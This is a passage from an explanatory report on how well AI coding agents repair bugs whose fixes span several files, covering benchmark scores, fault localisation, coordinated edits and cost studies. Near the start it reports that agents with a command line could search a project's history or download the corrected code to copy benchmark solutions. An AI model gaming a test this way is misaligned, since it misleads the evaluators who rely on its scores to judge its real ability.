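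The multi-file gap remained after the filtering. All ten submissions solved 61 of the uncontaminated tasks, 49 of which needed changes to only one file. All ten failed another 25, 15 of which needed changes to several files. Of these 86 tasks, the submissions solved 49 of the 59 single-file tasks (83%) and 12 of the 27 multi-file tasks (44%). The number of files may not fully explain the gap, because a third of the solved tasks had a description that suggested the fix and none of the failed ones did.

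Agents can also look up answers during the test. CAIS found that agents with a command line could search a project's stored history for the fix or download the corrected code, and it blocked both routes in its own runs. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

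### Passing the tests and being good enough to merge

METR's study of maintainers also shows how far test scores exceed merge rates. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with a 34% approval rate would therefore score 50%.

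After this adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24 points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The human patches averaged about 17 lines, so test scores were too high even for small fixes.

Senior SWE-Bench, a 2026 benchmark from the company Snorkel, makes this distinction in its scoring. The *basic solve rate* is the share of tasks for which the patch passes tests of the program's behaviour. The *tasteful solve rate* also requires good code that follows the project's conventions. Models can rank in opposite orders on the two rates. In early July, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported basic rates of 56.8% for GPT-5.5 and 46.5% for Fable 5, but tasteful rates of 15.9% and 29.1% respectively.

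*Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 62.1% on the basic measure and 34.7% on the tasteful one by the end of that month. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 33 of the 95 tasks tastefully, but only 13 tasks were solved tastefully by all three models. Two language models judge the quality of the code, so the tasteful rate is weaker evidence than the maintainers' decisions.

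### Several edits in one place

*Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to be evidence against the gap. The researchers gave six models 100 bugs in each of Java, JavaScript, Python and PHP, along with the failing tests. On the first attempt, the models produced a passing patch for 45% of bugs with a one-line fix, 34% of those with a longer fix in one block, and 28% of those that needed edits in several blocks. The researchers had expected a steeper fall and concluded that the models showed "good robustness" on more complex bugs.

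However, each of these bugs lay within a single function, which the prompt included. The models had to make several edits, but they didn't have to find the right files or keep them consistent. Their success rate still fell by more than a third.

Taking away that help had a much larger effect. In a separate experiment on 100 Java bugs, where the prompts did not include the failing tests, Campos and colleagues replaced the faulty function with three candidates chosen by a conventional fault-localisation tool. The right function was among the three for only 28 bugs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first-attempt success fell from 19% to 3%, mostly because the prompt no longer contained the code it needed to change.

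## Finding every place that a fix must change

Coding agents in 2026 almost always find at least one of the files that a bug fix must change, but they are less reliable at finding all of them, especially when the change is very large. When researchers gave agents the right files in advance, the number of failed tasks fell by only 3% to 14%, so most failures on ordinary bugs have other causes.

### Following a price through the shop

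The €2,000 shirt, whose price the shop now stores in cents but still charges in euros, shows what finding every place involves. Suppose seven of the shop's files have something to do with prices:

| File | What it does | Contains the word "price" | Needs a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `catalogue.py` | Stores the price in cents | Yes | No |
| `product_page.py` | Divides by 100 and shows €20 | Yes | No |
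| `search_filter.py` | Compares the price with a limit in cents | Yes | No |
| `basket.py` | Adds up prices as if they were euros | Yes | **Yes** |
| `checkout.py` | Copies the price into the order as `unit_amount` | Yes | No |
| `settings.yaml` | Lists the jobs to run after a payment | No | No |
| `invoice.py` | Prints `unit_amount` as if it were euros | No | **Yes** |

A customer reports paying €2,000 for a €20 shirt. An agent's search might go like this:

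1. The complaint is about the amount charged, so the agent opens `basket.py`, which adds up the order. The arithmetic looks fine.
2. The basket imports its prices from `catalogue.py`. The agent opens that file and finds that prices are now in cents, which explains the symptom.
3. Other code may make the same mistake, so the agent searches for "price" and gets five files. It has to read them all, because the product page and the search filter already handle cents correctly.
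4. In `checkout.py` the price gets a new name, `unit_amount`. A search for that name leads to `invoice.py`.

An agent that stops after the third step will repair the basket and leave the shop sending invoices for €2,000. Following function calls wouldn't lead it to `invoice.py`, because no other code calls that file directly. The shop runs it only because the settings file lists it as a job to run after each payment.

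Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, read 40 repair runs in which the agent had no help locating the fault. In 30 of them, the agent began by searching for a name from the bug report or the failing test. In 38, it went on to examine tests, calls or related code, and in 13 this changed its diagnosis of where the fault was.

*SHERLOC* (2026) found that, across five models and two agent programs, agents spent 48% of their turns locating the fault before they wrote a first patch.

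### One right place or all of them

Two measures separate finding one right place from finding them all. *Precision* is the share of the chosen places that really need a change. *Recall* is the share of the places needing a change that the agent chose:

```
precision = correct places chosen / all places chosen
recall    = correct places chosen / all places that need a change
```

In the shop, two files need a change:

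| Files chosen | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| `basket.py` only | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| The five files containing "price" | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| All seven files | 2 of 7 (29%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

Low precision only wastes time when an agent is reading code, but it can introduce new faults when the agent is editing. If the agent also divided by 100 on the product page, the shirt would appear to cost 20 cents. Low recall leaves part of the original fault in place, however good the individual edits are.

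Many published localisation scores count finding one right place as a success. *RepoRepair* (2026) compares a repair system of the same name, which uses generated documentation to find code, with a simpler tool, Agentless Lite. Agentless Lite succeeded if the one file it named appeared anywhere in the developers' patch, so naming `basket.py` alone would have counted. RepoRepair failed if it missed any relevant function or class. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (Xiao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difference for single lines, with models often identifying some of the faulty lines but not all of them.

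Researchers normally measure recall against the gold patch, although a correct repair may change other files. The shop could just as well convert the price in `checkout.py`, before the invoice reads it. An agent that did this would fix the bug but score only 50% recall. Shi, Yang and Chen compared passing patches that the same model had written for the same bug. The patches changed different files in 11.6% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 9.9% on Defects4J, and different lines in about 40% to 45%. The gold patch is therefore a fair guide to the files involved, but not to the exact lines.

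### Weaker models miss the file, stronger models miss the fix

Agents now find relevant files far more reliably than the keyword search in the original SWE-bench experiments. Shi, Yang and Chen ran GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on all of SWE-bench Verified and Defects4J. Without help, the agents opened at least one file from the gold patch in 88.6% to 99.4% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. On Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 99% of runs, usually within its first two steps.

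Opening the right file is easier than recognising it as the one to change. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, looked at where failed repairs first went wrong. A harness is the program around the model. They ran four open models on Verified in the same harness, then had GPT-5.5 read each failed run and pick the earliest stage that the agent had got wrong:

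| Model | Failed tasks | Finding the file | Finding the lines | Writing the patch | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 374 | 56.3% | 9.1% | 32.4% | 2.1% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 280 | 44.3% | 8.9% | 44.6% | 2.1% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 171 | 16.4% | 11.7% | 64.9% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 157 | 16.0% | 16.7% | 60.3% | 7.1% |

Patch-writing failures made up a larger percentage of the larger models' failures because those models failed to find the file less often, not because they got worse at writing patches. From the smallest Nemotron model to the largest, failures to find the file fell from about 211 to 28, while patch-writing failures barely changed, from about 121 to 111.

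GPT-5.5's labels look fairly reliable. Human annotators checked 50 of them and agreed with 87.5% to 100%, depending on the annotator. The cause of a failed search is less certain, because more than a quarter of the smallest model's runs ended without an edit, and some of its "file" failures may be runs where the model simply stopped. When Fan and colleagues removed the harness's planning feature, which keeps a to-do list in front of the model, file failures rose to 73.8% of that model's failures.

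The harness can limit a stronger model too. The Mistral model's share of file failures rose from 16.0% to 41.4% when it had only a command line instead of dedicated tools for searching, reading and editing.

Most tasks in Verified have a one-file gold patch, so these results mostly concern finding a single file. They can't show whether a model that finds one file a fix must change will also find the others.

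### Very large changes leave places out

The clearest evidence on whether models find every place that must change comes from two benchmarks of planned changes. They bear only indirectly on bug repair, because the changes are much larger than most fixes and the agent starts from a description of the desired result rather than a symptom.

*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from enhancement proposals, the documents in which open-source projects such as Python and Kubernetes plan major features. The average proposal has about 5,000 words, and the developers changed 65 files in a system of 2.4 million lines to implement it. The researchers tested 28 agents, each a combination of a model and a harness. The best two, both running Claude Opus 5, completed 14 of the 100 tasks.

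Peng and colleagues used fixed rules and a language model to divide each failed task among its likely causes, with the shares adding up to one. The average agent had about 93 failures that they could analyse. Localisation accounted for 30.9 of them, more than any other cause, and editing for 25.3. Of the localisation total, 30.0 came from cases where the agent changed some of the right files and modules but missed others.

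This problem persisted with a stronger model. Localisation was the largest cause of failure for Claude Opus 5 in all four harnesses that ran it.

However, agents sometimes left a file unedited even after finding it. Depending on the agent, the runs opened 46% to 86% of the existing files that the developers had changed, but edited only 37% to 65% of those files (leaving out one agent that often timed out). The agents may have failed to see that a change was needed, chosen a different design, or stopped before finishing.

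In a follow-up experiment, three agents also received a list of the files in the developers' solution and a specification of its programming interfaces:

| Agent | Proposal only | With file list and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

Knowing the locations may explain only part of these big gains, because an interface specification also settles design questions, such as what a new function should accept and return. Even with both kinds of help, the best agent failed two thirds of the tasks.

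Refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does, removes some of that uncertainty about design. For *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote precise descriptions of 170 refactoring tasks in seven programming languages. The developers' patches changed 11.5 files on average. GPT-5.2 achieved the best result, 41.2%, in the OpenHands harness but scored 21.8% in a simpler one, so part of the difficulty lay outside the model.

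Shi, Xu and colleagues then compared the size of the developers' patches with those of two agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. About nine in ten of the developers' patches changed 20 files or fewer, while about nine in ten of the agents' patches changed no more than about ten. The agents matched the developers on changes of up to about five files but fell behind on larger ones.

The agents often found and edited the central files correctly but missed other code that called them, configuration files and the data that tests rely on. This is a larger version of the web shop problem, in which a fix to the basket leaves out the invoice. Shi, Xu and colleagues attribute these omissions to agents losing track of a long plan rather than to poor searching. This is plausible because a refactoring description lists the components to change, and an agent that has changed one use of an old function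 can search for the rest by name. Failed runs also took more steps than successful ones, so the agents were not simply giving up early. Many of those steps were spent making edits, failing tests and undoing the edits.

### What a perfect list of files would fix

The most direct way to measure the cost of poor localisation is to supply the right locations and see how many more bugs the agent repairs. Al Awad and Ivanov (2026), in *Loc2Repair*, did this with three open models, Gemma 4, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5, on the 500 Verified tasks. Each model tried every task under four conditions, and in all of them it could still open and edit any file:

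| Files suggested to the agent | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7% |
| Files predicted by a small Qwen model | 48.9% |
| Files predicted by a small Gemma model | 49.1% |
| The files in the gold patch | 52.4% |

Perfect file lists raised the success rate by 7.7 points and reduced the number of failures across the three models from 830 to 714, or by 14%. At least 86% of the failures would therefore have remained even if every search had been perfect.

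The net figure combines 230 tasks that the models solved only with the gold files and 114 that they solved only without them. Correct hints probably didn't cause all 114 losses, because each model tried each task only once per condition and an agent's success varies from one run to the next.

Some of the gain may also have come from saving time. Al Awad and Ivanov counted a run as a failure if it produced no valid patch within 30 minutes, and the gold files shortened the average run by about two and a half minutes.

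A newer model gained less. Shi, Yang and Chen ran a similar test in October 2026 with GPT-5.6 Luna. They included 221 bugs from SWE-Bench Pro, 83% of which have gold patches covering several files. They also rewrote the Verified bug reports to remove clues about where the fault was, such as file and function names. The first row below repeats the pooled result from Al Awad and Ivanov for comparison:

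| Model and tasks | No hints | Gold files given | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three open models, Verified | 44.7% | 52.4% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Verified | 73.4% | 74.2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Verified without location clues | 68.4% | 72.4% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Pro bugs | 50.2% | 52.0% | 4% |

The Pro result matters most for multi-file faults. Even with the complete list of files that the developers changed, the agent failed to fix 106 of the 221 bugs, compared with 110 without the list. Also naming the exact functions and classes reduced the failures to 102. Differences of four or eight bugs in single runs could easily be chance, but a large effect would probably have shown up. Pro's detailed task descriptions may already point to many of the files, which would make the list less useful.

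The Verified rows suggest that bug reports help the agent with localisation. GPT-5.6 Luna's solve rate fell by 5 points without the clues, and providing the gold files recovered 4 of those points. A customer who writes "my shirt cost €2,000" supplies no file names, so results from programmers' bug reports may understate how much localisation matters for a real shop.

Existing localisation tools did not give newer models even these modest gains. Shi, Yang and Chen tested six such tools in 18 combinations of tool, model and benchmark. Success fell slightly in 17 and rose by 0.4 points in the other, but none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In contrast, the small models' predictions in *Loc2Repair* helped all three open models. Those open models were weaker than the newer ones, and the harness study found that weaker models fail more often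 at the search.

### Whether localisation is the main bottleneck

*BLAgent* (2026) presents a system for finding faulty files and describes localisation as a major bottleneck. It attributes only 18.1% of failures to errors in writing the patch after every localisation step had succeeded. In one of the other failures, from the web framework Flask, the developers had changed several methods but the model identified only one.

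That analysis used a repair process with separate stages, in which an early mistake carries through to the patch. Some localisation errors were only formatting problems that prevented the repair program from reading the function names in the model's output. An agent that can search again after a failed test may recover from both kinds of mistake. Shi, Yang and Chen's agents sometimes received only wrong files from a localisation tool and began with them. In 13 of the 18 combinations, more than half of these agents still reached a file from the gold patch later.

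Localisation is therefore plausibly the main bottleneck for weaker models, staged systems and very large changes. It is not the main bottleneck for recent agents on the bugs in Verified and Pro, because nearly all their failures remain even when they are given a perfect list of files.

Specialised software can be hard at both stages. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) tested models on LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler components, and found that they missed many of the files and functions that needed changing, even when the prompt named the faulty component.

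Telling a model which code to change can do little to help it repair a bug. *SoK* (2026) tested thirteen ways of generating patches for 80 crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Without help, the patches changed at least one correct file 55% to 66% of the time. Specifying which files or functions to change raised that to between 95% and 100%, but no method repaired more than five of the 80 crashes. These bugs were unusually difficult, since the kernel's developers had needed to revise their first fix for every one.

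## Making edits in several files agree

A model that knows where to edit must still write edits that work together. Agents have become much better at this. In a study run mostly in late 2025, the two strongest agents passed the tests on 89% of bugs whose fixes span several files. An earlier model, answering a single prompt, had passed on 21% of a nearly identical set. Tasks that require coordinated changes to two separate projects remain difficult. In a November 2026 study, the best of five models failed about four in ten of them.

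### How small errors add up

Suppose a patch needs *n* edits, each edit is right with probability *p*, and the edits succeed or fail independently. The patch is right only if every edit is right:

```
chance that the whole patch is right = p × p × ... × p = pⁿ
```

If each edit independently has a 90% chance of being right, a patch with four edits has a 66% chance of being entirely right, and a patch with eleven has a 31% chance. Four and eleven are roughly the average numbers of files changed in SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-Bench ProMax.

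Checking helps a great deal. If the compiler and the tests expose 80% of the wrong edits and the model corrects them, the error rate per edit falls from 10% to 2%:

| Chance that each edit is right | 2 edits | 4 edits | 11 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 31% |
| 98% | 96% | 92% | 80% |

Real edits are rarely independent, though. In the web shop, a model that takes into account that the catalogue now stores cents will probably get both the basket and the invoice right, and one that doesn't will get both wrong. If all the edits succeeded or failed together, eleven edits would succeed as often as one.

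Edits that would each work alone can also fail when combined. Suppose the model changes `checkout.py` to store the price in euros instead of cents, and also changes `invoice.py` to divide the stored price by 100. Either edit alone would fix the invoice, but with both, the customer gets an invoice for 20 cents instead of €20.

Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi²Fixer*, found three common relationships between the edits in Defects4J fixes:

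- **Similar edits.** One bug in a charting library needs the same check for a missing value on two different objects.
- **An edit that prepares for another.** A function that opens a file has to exist before other code can call it.
- **An edit that forces another.** If a function takes different inputs, every call to it must change too.

Similar edits tend to succeed or fail together, so multiplying their separate success rates underestimates the chance that all of them succeed. When one edit relies on another, a model can write each one sensibly and still produce a broken patch.

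### Measuring how scattered a fix is

*Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to describe a fix with several hunks. *Hunk divergence* scores how much the edits differ. *Spatial proximity* sorts fixes into five classes by how far apart the edits are.

Hunk divergence starts with a score for each pair of edits:

```
pair score      = L × (S + w × F) / (1 + w)
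hunk divergence = ln(n) × average pair score
```

*L* is the difference in wording between the two edits. *S* is the distance between them in the file's syntax tree, which represents the nested structure of the code, or 1 if they are in different files. *F* is the distance between their folders, or 0 if they are in the same file. All three range from 0 to 1. The weight *w* is 2 for edits in different files, and *n* is the number of hunks.

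Suppose the shop keeps its basket file in `src/main/shop/store/orders` and its invoice file in `src/main/shop/store/billing`. These paths share four of their five parts, so *F* is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Both edits divide a price by 100, so take a moderate 0.6 for *L*:

```
pair score      = 0.6 × (1 + 2 × 0.2) / 3 = 0.28
hunk divergence = ln(2) × 0.28            = 0.19
```

Five edits that differed this much would score 0.45, close to the median of 0.42 for the Java bugs that Nashid and colleagues examined.

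The score measures how different the edits are but doesn't measure whether one depends on another. Identical edits score 0 even when they are in unrelated parts of a program. Calculating the score also requires the developers' fix, so a programmer can't use it to predict how hard a bug will be.

The five proximity classes are simpler. The last column gives the share of bugs in each class for which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a passing patch from a single prompt:

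| Class | Where the edits are | Java bugs | Passed by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | One function | 59 | 49% |
| Cluster | One file, several functions | 185 | 24% |
| Orbit | Several files in one package (a folder of related code) | 67 | 24% |
| Sprawl | Packages whose paths share more than three levels | 50 | 22% |
| Fragment | Packages whose paths share three levels or fewer | 11 | 0% |

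The shop's fix would be in the Sprawl class.

### One prompt and one patch

The 372 bugs in the table are all the bugs with multi-hunk fixes in a slightly older version of Defects4J. Nashid and colleagues gave six models one attempt at each bug, using a test platform called BIRCH. The prompt included the exact location of the fault, a description, the failing tests and their error messages. The best model, o4-mini, produced fixes that passed the tests for 100 bugs (26.9%). GPT-4.1 did so for 82, and Amazon's Nova Pro came last with 33.

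The Java compiler rejected 215 of o4-mini's 372 patches, so most of its failures never reached the tests. Of the 157 patches that compiled, 100 passed. Some compiler errors come from edits that disagree, such as when one edit renames a function and another still uses the old name. Others are slips such as a missing bracket, and the totals don't separate the two. Showing o4-mini the whole file cut the compiler failures to 81 but added only five passes.

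The success rate halved when the edits spanned several functions in the same file instead of one function, but it barely changed further when they spanned different files. The prompt gave the locations, so these results don't measure how hard it is to find the files.

No model passed any of the 11 Fragment bugs without extra help. That is too few bugs to establish the "hard boundary" that Nashid and colleagues describe. If o4-mini had the same 22% success rate on Fragment bugs as on Sprawl bugs, it would still fail all 11 by chance about one time in 15. It passed three of them once it also received similar past fixes and error messages from its own failed attempts.

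### Four agents on 404 bugs

*Beyond Accuracy*, a later study by Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), tested four commercial coding agents on the same 372 Java bugs and on 32 Python bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a combined collection called PolyHunk. The Java runs took place between September and November 2025, and the Python runs in April and May 2026.

| Agent and model | Changed every file the developers changed | Patch compiled | Passed all tests |
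|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 100% | 92.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 75.2% | 98.8% | 87.4% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.3% | 93.8% | 43.1% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3 Coder Flash | 40.3% | 97.0% | 27.0% |

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. From a single prompt, it produced passing patches for 50 of the 372 Java bugs, and 290 of its patches did not compile. As an agent, it produced passing patches for 155, even without being told where the faults were. Part of the gain may come from reasoning, which the researchers had switched off in the single-prompt test, but compiler errors also nearly disappeared, as we would expect when a model can check its edits.

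Nashid and colleagues conclude that success falls as the edits spread out. The results by class support this for the weaker agents:

| Class | Bugs | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | 65 | 100% | 92% | 49% | 25% |
| Cluster | 201 | 93% | 85% | 50% | 32% |
| Orbit | 72 | 88% | 90% | 26% | 19% |
| Sprawl | 51 | 92% | 92% | 35% | 24% |
| Fragment | 15 | 87% | 73% | 33% | 13% |

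The pattern is clearer when the classes are grouped by number of files. Gemini CLI passed 50% of the bugs with a one-file fix and 30% of those with a multi-file fix, and Qwen Code passed 30% and 20%. The gap was small for Claude Code, at 95% and 89%. Codex had no such gap and passed 86% of the one-file bugs and 89% of the multi-file bugs. Its lower score on Fragment bugs reflects 11 passes out of 15, two fewer than Claude Code.

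Divergence remained a better guide to difficulty than the number of files. The bugs that Claude Code failed had an average divergence of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for those it passed. Of the 12 bugs that all four agents failed, seven needed edits in only one file, and eight came from a single project, JacksonDatabind, part of the Jackson library. That project's behaviour often depends on labels attached to the code and on types that the program determines only as it runs.

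### What failed runs cost

Agents rarely gave up early on a bug they could not fix. Failed runs took longer than successful ones and cost more, at November 2025 prices:

| Agent | Average successful run | Average failed run | Total cost per passing bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $1.88, 6 minutes | $3.69, 11 minutes | $2.17 |
| Codex | $0.17, 5 minutes | $0.30, 22 minutes | $0.22 |
| Gemini CLI | $0.37, 3 minutes | $2.02, 8 minutes | $3.05 |
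| Qwen Code | $0.49, 6 minutes | $0.62, 8 minutes | $2.17 |

The last column divides an agent's total spending, including on failed attempts, by the number of bugs it repaired. Failed attempts accounted for 88% of Gemini CLI's spending, so it cost more per repair than Claude Code even though its successful runs were cheap. Codex did not log its token use, so the researchers estimated it from the text of its prompts and responses, which makes its figures less certain than the others.

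Gemini CLI also edited without checking more often in its failed runs. Three edits in a row, with no build or test between them, made up 11.6% of three-step sequences in its failed runs and 4.5% in successful ones. The weaker agents also often made the code worse. On average, a Gemini CLI patch left about two more tests failing than before, and the worst one broke 488. Claude Code and Codex patches reduced the number of failing tests by about two.

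### Passing without changing every file

Claude Code passed the tests on 375 bugs but changed all the files in the developers' fix on only 267, so at least 108 of its passing patches left out a file that the developers changed.

In Codec, a Java library for encoding text, comparing two results could crash the program if a value was missing. The developers fixed this by deleting one file, adding a safe comparison function to a second, and using that function in a third. Claude Code put the checks for missing values directly into the third file. Both fixes stopped the crash and passed the tests, though the developers' version also tidied up the library.

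The study counts a patch as a repair if it passes the tests, without a manual check of whether it is correct. Other short patches may therefore be incomplete in ways that the tests miss, as with the one-file patches in Ganhotra's comparison.

Hu and colleagues made that check for their own system, on the same 372 Java bugs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 162 patches passed and 129 were correct, so a fifth of the passing patches were wrong. With GPT-3.5, more than a quarter were wrong. If a fifth of Claude Code's passing patches were also wrong, its success rate would be about 74% instead of 92.8%, though a newer model may well make fewer such mistakes.

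The test conditions also favored the agents. On the Java bugs, they could run the failing tests and the full test suite any number of times, and success meant passing those same tests. The bugs are also old and public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

Many of these bugs also may not need coordinated edits. *Towards Effective Multi-Hunk Bug Repair* (2024) argues that Defects4J is full of "divisible" bugs, each of which is several independent bugs that cause different failures. An agent can fix those one at a time, guided by a separate failing test for each. The 89% pass rate on multi-file bugs is therefore good evidence that late-2025 agents could make several edits in one repair, but weaker evidence that they could make interdependent edits agree.

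### When edits disagree

Three of the 12 bugs that no agent fixed show how a partial change can fail. In the clearest case, from the Closure JavaScript compiler, the developers changed three files, but Claude Code and Codex each changed only two of them. Those edits altered how the compiler represents the names of an object's properties and fixed most of the failing tests, but the third file still relied on the old representation. Both patches caused the same two new test failures, which were clues to the missing edit, but neither agent used them to find it.

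The same thing can happen inside a single function. A bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, involved data that could arrive as text or as raw bytes. Three agents converted bytes to text at the start of the function but left the later comparisons unchanged. The original test still failed, and some tests that had passed before now failed too.

Fixing the most scattered bug in the collection required 26 edits in 16 files of JacksonDatabind. Many of the edits repeated the same change, replacing one way of getting an error message with another. Claude Code changed three of the 16 files. Codex changed two of them and two other files that did not need changing. Gemini CLI made 51 edits, all in one file. The agents had worked out a rule for one place but failed to apply it everywhere. Nashid and colleagues suggest that an agent should list every place that needs the change before editing,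 then check them off.

### Losing a correct edit

Even a correct edit may not remain in the final patch. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 16,758 agent runs with the developers' fixes to see where each failure began. The runs used GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and five Qwen3 models. On SWE-bench Verified, in two of the three agent programs tested, 60% to 69% of the failures by the five more capable models came after the agent had edited at least half of the functions that the developers changed. This figure would include a failed run that edited only one of the two functions in a fix.

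Kim and colleagues then sorted 914 of these failures from one program, SWE-Agent. They call the largest group, 39.7%, *coherence collapse*. In these runs, the agent reached the right code but abandoned or damaged its own earlier work in the final patch. In 266 of them, it edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits lasted. In another 97, it wrote a fix similar to the developers' and later overwrote or corrupted it.

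In five of those 97 runs, the agent had at one point written exactly the developers' fix. Kim and colleagues recovered the five lost versions, and all of them passed the full test suite. Saving promising patches as the agent works could prevent some failures, but probably not many. Five is about half a percent of the 914, and adding the near matches brings the total to only 30. The researchers also had the developers' fix to show them which versions to recover, while an agent in ordinary use would have to recognise a good version from its own tests.

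The fixes in this study changed an average of 1.4 files, so coherence collapse is not specific to multi-file bugs. It may matter more for them, because repeated edits with no lasting result were more common in long runs. But those edits could also be what made the runs long, since an agent that keeps undoing its work takes longer. On PolyBench, a benchmark with four programming languages, more of the failures happened earlier. GPT-5 had edited the right functions in only 31% of its failures there, compared with 68% on SWE-bench Verified.

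### Changes that two projects must share

Testing whether a model can make edits agree requires tasks whose tests fail if any part of the fix is missing. In *CrossSWE*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 171 such tasks, each covering at least two repositories, the separate stores of code that different projects keep. They kept a two-repository task only if its target tests passed with both of the developers' patches and failed with either patch alone or with neither.

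One task involves oauth2-proxy, which handles logins, and Higress, which routes web traffic. Renewing a login session merged several cookies into one, and the login failed. The repair has to make oauth2-proxy keep the cookies as a list and make Higress send each one separately. If only oauth2-proxy changes, Higress receives a list it can't handle.

Chen and colleagues ran five models in the same simple agent program. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 58.5% of the tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 52.6%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 50.3%, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 45.0% and GLM-5.3 Flash 43.9%. When the researchers read the failed runs, they found that the main cause was most often inconsistency between the repositories, such as incompatible interfaces or data formats. This accounted for 44% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, 41% each of Claude's and GLM's, and 29% of DeepSeek's.

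These tasks are also large, which alone could make them hard. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues turned the 165 two-repository tasks into 330 one-sided tasks, in which the agent could see both repositories but had to change only one. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 64.5% of the one-sided tasks, six points more than when it had to change both sides. For DeepSeek the difference was nine points.

This gives a rough test of the *p*-to-the-*n* calculation. If the two sides were independent, a model that solved 64.5% of the single sides would solve about 42% of the joint tasks, but GPT-6.1 Sol solved 58.5%. The model was evidently more likely to solve one side of a task if it solved the other, probably because some tasks are easier or better described than others.

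The researchers blamed inconsistency for 44% of the failures on joint tasks, or about 18% of all joint tasks. The six-point difference is small by comparison, probably because one-sided tasks pose much of the same problem. Code written for one repository still has to fit the other, even when only one of them changes.

Only 22 of the 171 tasks are bug fixes. Most of the rest add features or change how two programs communicate, and for more than half, the developers' patch changes over ten files. The results are therefore better evidence about coordinated development in general than about repairing a typical multi-file fault.

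### Repairing one part at a time

Some repair systems try to reduce the problem by dividing a large fix into smaller ones. *PReMM* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups faulty functions that depend on one another, then repairs each group separately. Two agents with different roles share the work of analysing the fault and writing the patch. PReMM correctly fixed 307 Defects4J bugs, 102 more than ThinkRepair, an earlier system.

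Much of that lead comes from PReMM attempting more kinds of bugs. According to the comparison by Hu and colleagues, ThinkRepair's 205 fixes came from a test on single-function bugs only, while PReMM tried all 835 bugs. Of PReMM's 102 additional fixes, 45 were for multi-function bugs. The other 57 were for single-function bugs, where dividing the fix between functions could not have helped.

Multi²Fixer, the system built by Hu and colleagues, divides the work further and repairs one hunk at a time. It starts with the faulty functions already identified and proceeds as follows:

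1. A *coordinator* model maps how the hunks depend on one another and chooses which to repair next.
2. Three *proposer* models each write a candidate edit for that hunk.
3. The coordinator picks the candidate that best fits the bug report and the edits already accepted, then updates its map.
4. Once every hunk has an edit, the system compiles and tests the whole patch, and a model revises it if it fails.

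One bug in Mockito, a Java testing tool, shows why the order of writing edits might matter. A setting that a user switched on was overwriting another setting. The fix needs one edit that records the user's choice and a second that reads the record and acts on it, so writing the first edit determines what the second has to read.

Hu and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones on the 372 multi-hunk bugs. The figures are correct fixes, checked by hand:

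| Method | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All hunks at once | 52 | 73 |
| One at a time, in random order | 79 | 113 |
| One at a time, in the order of the developers' patch | 81 | 116 |
| One at a time, in the coordinator's order | 89 | 129 |

Most of the improvement came from taking the hunks one at a time. Random order did almost as well as the developers' order, and letting the coordinator choose the order added only 8 to 13 fixes. This would make sense if many of the bugs are divisible, because the order of independent repairs doesn't matter. Part of the gain may come from having three candidates for each hunk. *CascadeFix* (Zhang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) plans linked edits in a related way, based on whether one faulty place uses another, copies it or lies near it.

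Dividing the work did not solve the problem of very large fixes. On 11 of the 16 bugs with ten or more hunks, Multi²Fixer's coordinator kept returning to hunks it had already repaired until it ran out of steps. In a sample of 20 failures, seven involved edits that each depended on several others, so the system could not settle one edit before starting the next, whatever order it used.

General-purpose agents have since overtaken these specialised systems, at least on test results. On the 372 Java bugs, Multi²Fixer with Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced passing patches for 162. Claude Code with the newer Sonnet 4.5 did so for 347, without a separate coordinator or being given the fault locations.

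## Business rules that the code does not state

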